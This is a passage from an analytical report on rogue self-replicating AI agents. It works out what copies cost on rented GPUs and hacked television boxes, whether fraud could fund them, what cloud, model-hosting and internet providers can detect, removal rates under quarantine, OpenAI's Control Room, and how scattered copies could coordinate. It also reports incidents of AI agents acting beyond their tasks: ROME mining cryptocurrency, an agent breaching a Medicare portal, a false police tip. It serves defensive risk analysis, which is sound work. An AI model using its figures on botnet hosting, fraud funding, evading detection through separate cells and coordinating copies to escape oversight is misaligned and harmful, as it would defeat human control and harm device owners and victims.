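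An agent pays nothing for the devices it takes over, but their owners pay for the electricity. If each of Zhou and Freeman's 15 television boxes draws 5 watts, running one copy of Gemma on them uses about 36 cents of electricity a day. The copy generates 0.39 tokens a second, so the electricity costs $11 per million tokens. That is nearly five times the full cost of tokens from the busy H100 server, which runs a much stronger model. The two million boxes in the Kimwolf botnet have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, which would rent for only about $2,600 a day.

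The table compares these settings. The RTX 3090 in the second-to-last row runs a 27-billion-weight model, stored at half a byte per weight, at an assumed 50 tokens a second. The scattered cards in the third row have 20-megabit connections and 25 milliseconds of latency per hop, as in the earlier estimate for 21 home computers.

| Hardware | Model | Tasks at once | Cost per day | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
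|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rented H100s | Muse Spark Open | 1 | $526 | 63 | $97 |
| Eight rented H100s | Muse Spark Open | 100 | $526 | 2,700 | $2.26 |
| 21 rented RTX 3090s in 21 places | Muse Spark Open | 1 | $86 | 1.5 | $660 |
| 21 bought cards in one room | Muse Spark Open | 1 | $35 | 26 | $15 |
| 21 bought cards in one room | Muse Spark Open | 30 | $61 | 500 | $1.40 |
| One rented RTX 3090 | 27 billion weights | 1 | $4 | 50 | $0.94 |
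| 15 hacked television boxes | 26 billion weights | 1 | $0.36, which the owners pay | 0.39 | $11 |

Scattering a large model is by far the most expensive choice, at nearly 300 times the cost per token of the full server, because the agent pays for 21 cards that sit idle almost all the time due to network delays. A small model on one card avoids this problem, and almost anyone can afford its $4 a day. The bought cards look surprisingly cheap when they are busy, but the estimate leaves out repairs, labour and the software's inefficiency on unusual machines.

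The table omits agents that use a hosted model because they pay the hosting company's price per token. That price already includes the saving from batching, so even an agent with one small job benefits from the data centre's scale.

### What an agent could earn

An agent that sells lawful work competes with companies that sell the model's output directly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answers PhD-level science questions for $0.0004 each and gets 75% right. If an answer takes 1,000 tokens, an agent running one task on its own H100 server would spend about 10 cents on it, or 240 times as much. Even with a full batch, the agent's cost would be nearly six times Luna's price, so it could not support itself by selling answers.

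Finished work pays better because the buyer is also paying for someone to organise and check it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a test of six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two that score highest on its capabilities index. A hosted-model agent might still find less demanding customers, especially with a person to catch its mistakes.

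An agent that runs its own open-weight model is in a weaker position. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. But it passed 42% of the hidden checks on a test of rewriting programs in another programming language, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 78%. Few customers would pay for a program that fails more than half its tests. The agent also needs a way to receive money, and the models in AISI's 2025 tests could not pass the identity checks that many payment services require.

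Fraud has no such quality standard. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion for losses to business email scams in 2023. One per cent of that would rent about 150 H100 servers for a year, enough for 15,000 tasks at once. Computing would not be a large expense. Puri, a researcher at RAND, estimates that ten V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017, could run any of the harmful campaigns in the study, but concedes that models small enough for this may not yet be good enough.

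The $2.9 billion shows that there is money to take, but it is a poor guide to how much an agent could get. It measures what victims lost, which is more than criminals kept. Existing criminals can use the same models, so an agent's only obvious advantage over them is cheap labour. Crime is also more likely than lawful work to attract the police, because each victim may report it.

### The break-even point

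To cover its costs, an agent has to earn, for each task it completes, at least the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. The table uses tasks of 50,000 tokens.

| Hardware | Cost per attempt | Break-even at 80% success | At 40% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 rented RTX 3090s in 21 places | $33 | $41 | $83 | $330 |
| Eight H100s, one task | $4.83 | $6.04 | $12 | $48 |
| Eight H100s, 100 tasks | $0.11 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $1.13 |
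| One RTX 3090, small model | $0.05 | $0.06 | $0.12 | $0.47 |

These are tiny sums for work that might take a person hours. The small model's low cost is a little misleading, because it would succeed less often than the large one on the same task. Each of its attempts costs less than half as much, so it is still cheaper per success on easy work, but the large model becomes cheaper once it succeeds more than about two and a half times as often.

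That happens quickly on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and the agent can't recover from a mistake, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 0.6%. On the full H100 server, that drop in accuracy raises the break-even payment from 31 cents to $19.

Failures also cost more than tokens. Someone has to check the work, customers want refunds, and accounts with many complaints may close. If each failure costs f, then

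break-even payment = (cost per attempt + (1 − success rate) × f) ÷ success rate.

If each failure costs $2 (f = $2), the full server must earn 64 cents per completed task to break even at 80% success, and $19 at 10%. If failures cost nothing, the same drop in success would raise the break-even payment only from 14 cents to $1.13. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article similarly says that in ordinary business use, retries, checking and human approval make up much of the cost and probably get cheaper much more slowly than tokens.

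Finding enough work may be harder still. A full H100 server attempts about 4,700 of these tasks a day and completes nearly 1,900 at a 40% success rate. The 28-cent payment breaks even only if customers pay for every completed task. With ten paying customers a day, the agent needs $53 from each. It could rent the server only when it has work and otherwise keep a small model running on a $4 card, but it would then operate like a cautious small business and would not multiply quickly.

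An agent that has to pay for its machines out of income can grow only as fast as that income allows, and one that only breaks even cannot grow at all. If income is 20% above costs, every five copies can pay for a sixth, provided the sixth also finds customers. The doubling times of an hour or two for copies on servers therefore assume free machines or a large reserve of money.

### How fast the costs are falling

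All of these costs are for late 2026. Roodman and Bye found that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A 75% score on science questions cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 1/725 as much less than 18 months later. If an agent benefited fully from this trend, its $4.83 attempt would cost 37 cents a year from now.

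How quickly the cost of an ability falls depends on the ability's age and difficulty. Costs fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year for MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, and 3.2-fold a year for the harder AIME 2024 competition. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect guide to actual costs.

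An agent that runs its own hardware would also miss part of the decline in hosted-model prices. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competition brings the price down. Another commenter on their article points out that investors are subsidising the prices. An agent using a hosted model benefits from both the competition and the subsidies, but neither makes a rented H100 cheaper. To cut its costs, an agent that rents GPUs needs better or smaller models, or faster software, and in 2026 it has had to find these while rents were rising.

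Smaller models are the most important change for scattered copies, because a machine can't run a model at all without enough memory. Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which passes on some of the larger models' abilities. Puri analysed more than 5,000 open-weight models and found that the size needed to average 35% on six tests fell about tenfold in a year. At that rate, a model as good as Muse Spark Open would need about 82 billion weights after one year and 8 billion after two. At half a byte per weight, the first would fit on two or three gaming cards and the second on a recent phone.

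Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that ran on one consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several tests. If that lag holds, a household computer in late 2027 could run a model comparable to the best models of late 2026.

That conclusion is probably too strong for the work a rogue agent needs to do. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned small models to do well on popular tests. Older tests also make models look closer in ability than they are, since most good models now get nearly everything right. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on the science questions and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93%. On ExploitBench, a much harder security test, they scored 21% and 57%. A small model could match an older large one on exam questions and still make too many mistakes in a 100-step task.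 Its tokens would be almost free, but each completed task would be expensive because so many attempts would fail.

### Rivals get cheaper models too

In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because the leading companies' models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. He is writing about competition between companies, but the argument also applies to an agent selling its work. When its costs fall, every competitor's costs fall too, and customers expect lower prices.

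This can turn a profitable agent into an unprofitable one. Suppose an agent rents B200s and sells its work for twice what the tokens cost. If it keeps the same model for three months while its rent rises by 40%, as the B200's did, and the market price of its work falls by 47%, it spends 1.4 for every 1.06 it earns. 中财网 warns ordinary users of rented chips about the same problem. Better models would help, but the agent would have to keep finding and installing them to stay in business.

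The agent's rivals are also adding hardware. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing power. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. An agent with $29 million a year, the 1% share of email fraud, would have about 1/1,400 of Anthropic's computing budget at that quarter's rate. To keep up with Anthropic's growth, the agent would have to quadruple its income every year.

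Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models. That is about 130,000 times the fraud-funded agent's 15,000 simultaneous tasks. Keeping up in quality is also expensive. *The Price of Progress* finds that running the leading models costs 3 to 18 times more each year, as they grow and write more tokens per answer.

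Being so far behind matters only when the agent has to outdo someone else, as when it competes for customers or attacks systems whose defenders use better models. An agent that needs only a fixed level of ability, such as enough to run a simple online service or install itself on an unprotected server, benefits fully from falling costs, however much its rivals spend. A scattered population could therefore become able to support itself within a year or two, even as its share of the world's computing power shrinks.

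## What providers can detect and how fast copies can be removed

A population of copies that covers its costs will still shrink if defenders shut copies down faster than new ones start. Defenders have to find a copy before they can shut it down, and each company or person who could find one sees only part of what an agent does. A rental company sees the machine, a company that hosts the model sees the text that goes through it, an internet provider sees traffic, and a device's owner often sees nothing.

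### Cloud and GPU-rental companies

A company that rents out servers knows who opened each account, how they pay and which machines they use. It can also measure how much data enters and leaves each machine, and where the data goes. It doesn't normally look at a customer's files or memory, so it can't easily tell a server generating text for an escaped agent from one doing the same for a small business.

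In one documented case, network traffic alone was enough to trigger an alert. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a research team linked to Alibaba was training an agent called ROME on Alibaba Cloud's servers when the cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside break-in. They then compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the agent itself had opened a connection to an outside machine and used the team's GPUs for mining, though its tasks called for neither.

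The cloud company could see the symptom, but only its customer had the records that explained it. If an agent rents a server itself, the agent is the customer, and only it has those records. Mining is also easier to recognise than most activities because mining software exchanges distinctive messages with known networks.

Rental companies could also check who their customers are, but US law requires little checking. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train very large models. The White House revoked the order behind the reporting duty a year later, and the department had not adopted the identity rule by the end of 2025. Sanctions law imposes a much narrower duty, which is not to serve certain people. India is stricter than the US. A 2022 directive from its computer emergency agency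 requires cloud companies to keep customers' validated names and addresses for at least five years.

One participant in an online discussion of rogue agents reported renting three servers with eight H100s each without any identity check. This is only an anecdote, but each server could hold a copy of Muse Spark Open. Identity checks stopped the models that Black and colleagues tested in 2025, but they would be less effective against an agent with a human partner because they establish who is paying, not what the machine is doing.

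The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments share more information about such risks and track computing resources. That would help with an agent that rents machines from several companies, each of which sees only the part it hosts.

### Companies that host models

A company that hosts the agent's model can see much more, because it receives everything the model reads for the agent, including the agent's instructions, its notes and the results of its commands. OpenAI's developer page *Misalignment monitoring* describes software that reviews agents' reasoning and actions separately from the conversation and can stop the conversation if it finds a possible problem. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and that its coverage depends on how a developer's program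 uses the service. It also warns that the system can flag legitimate work, so a flag means only that somebody should review what the agent did.

The company hosting a model can also act on what it finds without anyone's help. If a thousand copies of an agent's program call that model, the company can stop them all by refusing their requests, even if they run in fifty countries and it doesn't know where the machines are. But it has to recognise which accounts belong to the agent, and it can't stop an agent that can switch to another company's model.

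When an agent runs on its own full copy of an open-weight model, no model provider sees its requests or has an account to close. The developer may have published the weights months earlier and receives nothing from the machines that run them. Guan and colleagues' experimental worm, for example, had no account that a hosting company could close. 爱范儿 makes the same point about television boxes, saying that closing an account with one AI service may not stop them all if many run their own copies. Somani and colleagues add that people can modify open models with little oversight, so the developer's safety tests may not apply to the version in use.

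A company can be slow to discover what its agents have done, even when it runs the model itself. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulated environment with no internet access. The environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

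In other incidents, the people affected did not find out for months. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October.

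These delays measure different things. A company may know about an incident for weeks before it tells anyone, so the Medicare case doesn't show how long detection took. But both agents ran where their developers could watch them, which is about the best situation for detection. Somani and colleagues found that detecting such incidents relies mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent validation. They also found no agreed threshold for triggering an emergency response.

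### Internet providers and device owners

An internet provider can see which addresses a customer's devices exchange data with, when and how much, though encryption usually hides the content. Providers are the best-placed observers of hacked household devices. Mirai, a family of malware, has built botnets from cameras, routers and similar devices since 2016. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) found in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* that 87.6% of Mirai-infected addresses belonged to home broadband networks and fewer than 1% to hosting companies, universities or governments.

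爱范儿 reports two signs of an AI replicator that a provider could look for. One is the transfer of several gigabytes of weights. A television box normally receives video and uploads very little, so uploading a 5-gigabyte model would be unusual. The other is steady traffic between the parts of a split model. If the activations for each token take up 10 kilobytes, a box in the 15-box Gemma setup would send only about 340 megabytes a day, but the traffic would run day and night between devices that would not normally communicate.

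Providers currently find most infected devices by other means. Mirai constantly contacts random internet addresses to find new targets, so researchers can detect it by recording traffic sent to unused addresses. On a typical day, this method found about 150 infected customers of the provider in Çetin and colleagues' study. The provider relied on a daily list from Shadowserver, a nonprofit that tracks hacked machines, and that list contained only about a tenth as many. An agent that needs a day or more to set up each copy may contact far fewer addresses than Mirai, so these methods might find it less often.

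Companies often monitor their internal networks for unusual transfers, but few homes have anything similar. An owner may notice that a device has become slow or hot but would have trouble telling why. In *Relative Deterrence*, a blog post on the Anthropic experiments, Henry (2026) counts 52 devices on one home router and argues that owners have mostly relied on not being worth an attacker's time. This protection weakens if the attacker is a program that can keep trying indefinitely.

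Owners can prevent an infection more easily than they can detect one. 爱范儿 advises them to turn off a television box's debugging access, which the end-to-end experiment used to get in, if they don't need it. Manufacturers can do more, and the UK and some other countries have banned default passwords on connected devices, which also protects against ordinary worms.

### When copies outpace removal

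Suppose a population of N copies doubles every T days if nobody removes any. After t days of copying alone, it has grown to N × 2^(t/T), which is the same as N × e^((ln 2 ÷ T) × t). If removal takes away copies at a steady rate of r per day, it multiplies the population by e^(−r × t) over the same period. Together, these give

copies after t days = N × e^((ln 2 ÷ T − r) × t).

The population grows only if the number multiplying t is positive, that is, if

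ln 2 ÷ doubling time > removal rate.

If copies are removed at a steady rate of r per day and would otherwise double every T days, an average copy lasts 1 ÷ r days and makes new copies at a rate of ln 2 ÷ T per day. It therefore makes ln 2 ÷ (T × r) copies before it is removed. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number, and as in an epidemic, the population grows if it is above one. Defenders don't have to find every copy, because the population dies out once the number is below one. 爱范儿 reports that Anthropic's researchers set defenders the goal of pushing it below that threshold.

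The number of copies grows only if they last on average more than 1.44 doubling times. The 27-billion-weight model on rented or hacked servers doubles every 2.2 hours, so a rental company would have to remove copies after about three hours on average to stop the growth. If each new server takes a week to obtain, the company has ten days. Anything that makes new machines harder to get, such as an identity check, therefore also gives defenders more time to find the existing copies.

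### How fast people clean up infected devices

Çetin and colleagues measured removal rates for household devices in a randomised trial with a European internet provider that had several million customers. Between November 2017 and April 2018, the provider quarantined 40 customers with Mirai infections, emailed 40 others and left 43 uninformed for 14 days. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 websites, including sites for security updates, webmail and online banking. Any attempt to browse elsewhere led to a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. Customers could release themselves by filling out a form describing what they had done.

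The researchers also followed three groups outside the trial: customers who had received an older version of the quarantine notice, customers of a cheaper subsidiary brand, and business customers. The last two groups received no notice.

To turn the results into removal rates, suppose that removal is exponential, so that the same fraction of the remaining infections disappears every day. If a fraction f is clean after 14 days, then

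removal rate = −ln(1 − f) ÷ 14.

With quarantine, f is 0.92 and the rate is 0.18 per day, which removes about 16% of the copies each day. Without notice, f is 0.74 and the rate is 0.096 per day. Dividing ln 2 by these rates gives the longest doubling time at which a population could still grow.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected (hours) | Copies must double within (days) |
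|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, improved notice | 40 | 92% | 26 | 3.8 |
| Quarantine, older notice | 97 | 88% | 27 | 4.6 |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 | 6.6 |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 | 7.2 |
| Subsidiary brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 | 7.2 |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 | 11.2 |

Email had no measurable effect. In interviews, only half of the customers who had been emailed remembered it, and some of those suspected a scam. Quarantine worked even though many customers misunderstood the problem. About a third ran a virus scanner on their computer, which can't clean a camera or a router, but about 40% disconnected a device, which is crude but effective.

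The next table applies the two main removal rates to the doubling times estimated for television boxes. The first two rows show the ends of the range for a 9-billion-weight model that inherits its predecessors' notes, and the third shows the slow end of the range without notes. The fourth shows the slow end for the 26-billion-weight Gemma, if every attempt succeeded.

| Doubling time with no removal | Without notice | With quarantine |
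|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | doubles every 1.6 days | doubles every 2.0 days |
| 59 hours | doubles every 3.7 days | doubles every 6.8 days |
| 96 hours | doubles every 9 days | halves every 97 days |
| 150 hours | doubles every 47 days | halves every 10 days |
| 10 days | halves every 26 days | halves every 6 days |

Quarantine would change the outcome only if the agent's doubling time were between about four and seven days. An agent that could install itself in a day and a half would easily spread faster than quarantine could contain it, and one that needed ten days would die out even if nobody sent any notices.

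### What the steady rate hides

Most of the clean-up in the study happened early. At a steady rate of 0.18 per day, 59% of the quarantined customers' devices would have been clean after five days, but 88% were. The remaining infections disappeared at only 4 or 5% a day, with or without quarantine, though the late rate for the quarantined group is based on about two customers. If these late rates continued indefinitely, the average infection would last 4.7 days with quarantine and 11.6 without. Growth would then require a doubling time shorter than 3.3 days with quarantine or 8.1 without, not far from the estimates of 3.8 and 7.2.

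The small samples cause more uncertainty than the shape of the curve does. With 40 customers, a measured 92% is compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 97%, which puts the threshold between 2.7 and 6 days.

About half of the cameras and video recorders were still infected after 14 days, compared with about a fifth of the routers and storage units, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. A population of copies on devices like the cameras could keep growing with a doubling time of up to 14 days. Business customers probably took longer to clear infections because they seldom switch their equipment off.

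Switching a device off and on again removes Mirai, because it runs only in working memory. This probably explains much of the clean-up among people who received no notice, 37% of whose infections disappeared within an hour. Çetin and colleagues warn that the high clean-up rates they found will not last if malware starts to survive restarts. One of the seven devices in their laboratory still had the malware's file in storage after a restart, though the program was no longer running.

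A cleaned device can also be reinfected. Six of the seven laboratory devices were reinfected after a restart, within 2 to 47 minutes on average. But only 5 of the 97 real customers who had received the older quarantine notice showed signs of infection in the following five months, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Henry points out that many of the devices an AI replicator would use can also be reinfected after a restart. Reinfection would mainly shorten the doubling time in the growth condition, because the agent would already know how to set up a device it had used before. Changing a device's password, however, removes it from the supply.

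Slow discovery is a bigger problem. The study measured time from when the provider received a report of an infection, and quarantine can't help before then. If every copy ran undisturbed for a week before anyone reported it, the average copy would last 12.5 days with quarantine, and a population that doubled every 8.7 days could keep growing. The reporting delays of 2026 were much longer than a week. In two months, a population that doubles every four days can double 15 times, so a single unnoticed copy could become more than 32,000 if it found enough devices.

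Providers also miss many infections. Suppose quarantine reached only one infected device in ten, as the Shadowserver list did on a typical day, and infections on the rest lasted as long as those of customers who received no notice. Copies would then have to double within 6.9 days to keep growing, compared with 7.2 days with no quarantine at all. In that case, finding more infected devices would help more than cleaning the known ones faster.

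Noroozian's *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* agrees that quarantine works but calls it costly and difficult to scale. More than half of the customers who received the improved quarantine notice called the provider's help desk, and one in ten complained that they couldn't work. If the two million devices in the Kimwolf botnet belonged to two million households, quarantining all of them would lead to about a million calls. Çetin and colleagues doubt that providers have enough incentive to do this.

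Mirai fits on a single device, but the 9-billion-weight model needs at least two television boxes, which favours the defenders. If losing either box stops the copy, copies disappear twice as fast as boxes do, and the population has to double within 1.9 days with quarantine, or 3.6 without, to avoid shrinking. Gemma needs 15 boxes, so even without notices, a copy with no spares would lose its first box after about 17 hours on average, long before it could finish a 71-hour installation. Spare boxes would keep it running, but the agent would have to find and set up each of them.

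### Stopping jobs in one place

Removal is much faster when every copy runs on machines that one company controls. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks all the jobs in which OpenAI's research models generate text, and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the system works. A monitoring model checks the research model's reasoning and actions, and sends the job's identification number to Control Room if the job has to stop. The next time the job requests text from the model, the software that runs the model checks the number and rejects the request. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking every one afresh. OpenAI hopes to eliminate this delay.

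If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again, so an agent could not free itself by disabling it. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs with its most advanced models. OpenAI's public services have a separate arrangement.

The 35 seconds start at the decision to stop, which can take far longer to reach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes rules under which a job continues for up to 30 minutes while staff check whether an alert is a false alarm. If they can't confirm that it is, the job stops. At 66 tokens a second, the speed of the H200 in the Llama example, an agent writes about 2,300 tokens in 35 seconds and nearly 120,000 in half an hour. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power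 used by the jobs it covers.

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its most advanced models without internet access and halts the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Speed matters most at this point because Control Room works by refusing requests to OpenAI's own machines, and a copy of the weights on someone else's server sends no requests there.

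### Stopping a system spread across the world

At the opposite extreme, the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes that an AI has spread around the world, is an imminent threat to humanity or the US government, and can survive without human maintainers. It considers only measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with global reach. It examines three such measures and finds none of them reliable.

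The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, where they produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse induces 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But a building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and data centres may offer similar protection. Nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

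Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of an attack. The pulses might also cripple the power grid and communications that people would need to fight the AI, while leaving shielded machines intact.

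A global internet shutdown would do less physical damage. Governments might interfere with the systems that route traffic or translate website names into addresses, or physically disconnect cables and exchanges. Vermeer expects that none of these methods would work completely, because the internet is redundant, and that essential services would suffer severely.

A shutdown would also affect some agents much more than others. A hosted-model agent would stop as soon as it lost contact with its host, and a model split between cities would stop as soon as its parts lost contact with each other. A full copy could keep working on its current machine but could no longer reach new machines or exchange messages with other copies.

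*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. Dormant copies may survive containment on scattered devices and start up again when the network returns, so governments would need to neutralise them before restoring the connections.

Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would spread through networks and compete with it for computing resources, while "hunter/killer" programs would find and destroy it. Both are speculative, and defenders might lose control of them as well. Such a program would have to get into the same private machines as the agent, and the growth condition would apply to it too.

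Vermeer's pessimism is persuasive for the scenario in the paper, but that scenario is much more extreme than most of the cases considered so far. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating parts of a network or cutting power to particular data centres, though he expects them to be critical to an overall strategy. Gruetzemacher's framework begins with measures like these and reserves shutdowns of national networks and power systems for the most severe cases. For a few hundred copies on rented servers, or a botnet of television boxes, quarantining machines and closing accounts are much more relevant than nuclear weapons.

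### Does size give an agent away?

People disagree about whether growth makes these agents easier to stop. Some argue that an agent leaves more evidence as it does more work. A commenter on the forum post *adaptive agentic worms are here* expects that a hundred simultaneous hacking campaigns against large American companies would attract attention very quickly. A participant in the online discussion of rogue agents adds that it is easier to prevent an agent from paying for computing power than to prevent the crimes that might raise the money.

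Another participant replies that an agent could operate as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own machines and security, so that discovering one would not reveal the others. Insurgent groups and hacker networks have often survived determined efforts to eliminate them. The participant concedes that the world could keep such an agent away from most GPUs, and that surviving this way would not by itself allow it to take over or cause great damage.

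The two sides are largely answering different questions, one about a single copy and the other about a large operation. If each copy has a 1% chance of discovery per day, a single copy lasts 100 days on average, but with 100 copies, defenders have a 63% chance of finding at least one on any given day. An income of $29 million a year could support 15,000 copies, and defenders would find about 150 of those a day, so a large operation can't stay secret for long.

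Finding every copy is much harder. Suppose the agent has 100 cells and defenders have a 95% chance of finding each one. On average they would find 95, destroying nearly all of the agent's capacity, but they would have only a 0.6% chance of finding all 100. This assumes that the cells have nothing in common. If they share a payment account, a hosting company or a software flaw, finding one can expose many others, and copies of the same model running the same program are likely to share something. Cells that avoid all contact also lose much of the benefit of belonging to one agent.

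The few surviving cells would matter mainly if defenders stopped looking for them. Five cells that doubled once a week would number 100 again after a month. If defenders kept removing cells at 0.18 per day, the rate achieved with quarantine, the five would shrink to one in about three weeks.

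## How separate copies can agree on a plan

Cells that never contact one another are hard to eliminate, but they can't change a plan together. This matters little when a thousand copies write articles for different customers, because they need only their starting instructions. But if they all pay rent from one account, two of them might spend the same money.

| Task | What the copies must agree on | If they lose contact |
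|---|---|---|
| Writing for separate customers | nothing after the start | work continues |
| Searching a long list | who takes which part | work continues, but nobody takes over a lost copy's part |
| Spending from one budget | every payment | some copies stop paying or risk overspending |
| Switching to a new goal or model | the new version and when it applies | copies follow different versions |
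| Acting at the same moment | the time | works only if they already know the time |

An agent can often avoid having to reach agreement by dividing a shared resource among its copies in advance. Ten copies that share $1,000 have to check with each other before every payment, unless each is given its own $100 to spend. But then one copy may run out while another has money to spare.

When the copies do need to agree, they face problems that computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. Some of the best-known results are proofs that certain guarantees are impossible, but each proof depends on assumptions that working systems can relax.

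### The two generals

Two generals are camped on opposite hills with an enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. General A proposes an attack at dawn but won't go ahead without knowing that the message arrived, so General B sends a confirmation. Now B needs to know that the confirmation arrived, and so on.

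If messages can be lost, no number of them is enough to guarantee that two generals attack together. Suppose some exchange did work, and take the shortest one. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

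*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyzes coordination in terms of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The paper proves that generals who are certain to attack together must have common knowledge of the attack. It also proves that messages that might get lost can't create common knowledge, because each one that arrives adds only one more level of "A knows that B knows".

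Even reliable messages cannot give copies common knowledge if their delay is uncertain. If a message might arrive at once or 0.2 seconds later, each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another 0.2 seconds. Ten levels take 2 seconds, and common knowledge is never reached because it needs infinitely many.

Real systems deal with this by accepting a small risk. If the network loses one message in a hundred at random, a copy that sends the same instruction five times has only a one-in-ten-billion chance that none arrives. The risk is larger in practice, because a broken cable would stop all five. Systems can also allow copies to act at nearly the same time instead of exactly together. If an instruction sent to every copy at once takes between 0.05 and 0.25 seconds to arrive, copies that act as soon as they receive it all do so within 0.2 seconds of each other.

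The proof also assumes that the generals start with no plan. If both had left home with orders to attack at dawn on Tuesday, they wouldn't need a messenger. Halpern and Moses note that with a shared clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. Copies that start with the same instructions and have accurate clocks can therefore act together without communicating. But if one later finds a reason to cancel, it faces the generals' problem again.

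### When a copy may have crashed

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) studies a network in which every message eventually arrives but one machine may stop without warning. Each machine starts with a 0 or a 1, and all must settle on the same value. The paper proves that no method can guarantee a decision if messages can take any length of time and the machines have no synchronised clocks.

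Agreement is difficult because the machines can't tell whether one that has gone silent is dead or just slow. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, but if they go ahead without it, it may turn out to have made a different decision.

The proof first shows that at least one starting position leaves the outcome open. Suppose every starting position had a fixed outcome. Changing one machine's value at a time leads from a position whose outcome is 0 to one whose outcome is 1, so one of these changes must flip the outcome. But if the machine whose value changed is silent from the start, the others can't tell the two positions apart and must make the same decision in both, which is a contradiction. The proof then shows that delaying the right message can always keep an open outcome open a little longer, so the machines may never decide.

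Such endless bad luck is very unlikely in practice. Fischer and colleagues say their result does not rule out practical solutions, which can make more realistic assumptions about timing or require a decision only with probability 1.

Most working systems use timeouts and majorities. Suppose five copies keep a shared record of decisions. One of them is the leader, and a decision is final once three copies, including the leader, have stored it. If the others hear nothing from the leader for two seconds, they elect a new one, which also takes three votes. Those voters then stop accepting proposals from the old leader. Any two groups of three out of five share at least one member, so at least one of the new leader's voters has stored each final decision. If the old leader was merely slow, the group has wasted some time but hasn't made two contradictory decisions. Paxos and Raft, two widely used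 methods, work roughly like this.

A group of five copies can lose two and still have the majority it needs to decide. If defenders remove each copy at the quarantine rate of 0.18 per day and the group replaces missing members once a day, it would lose its majority about once a month. With hourly replacement, it would do so about once in 27 years. On television boxes, where replacements might arrive only every two days, it would lose its majority about every 12 days. These figures assume that defenders find each copy independently of the others.

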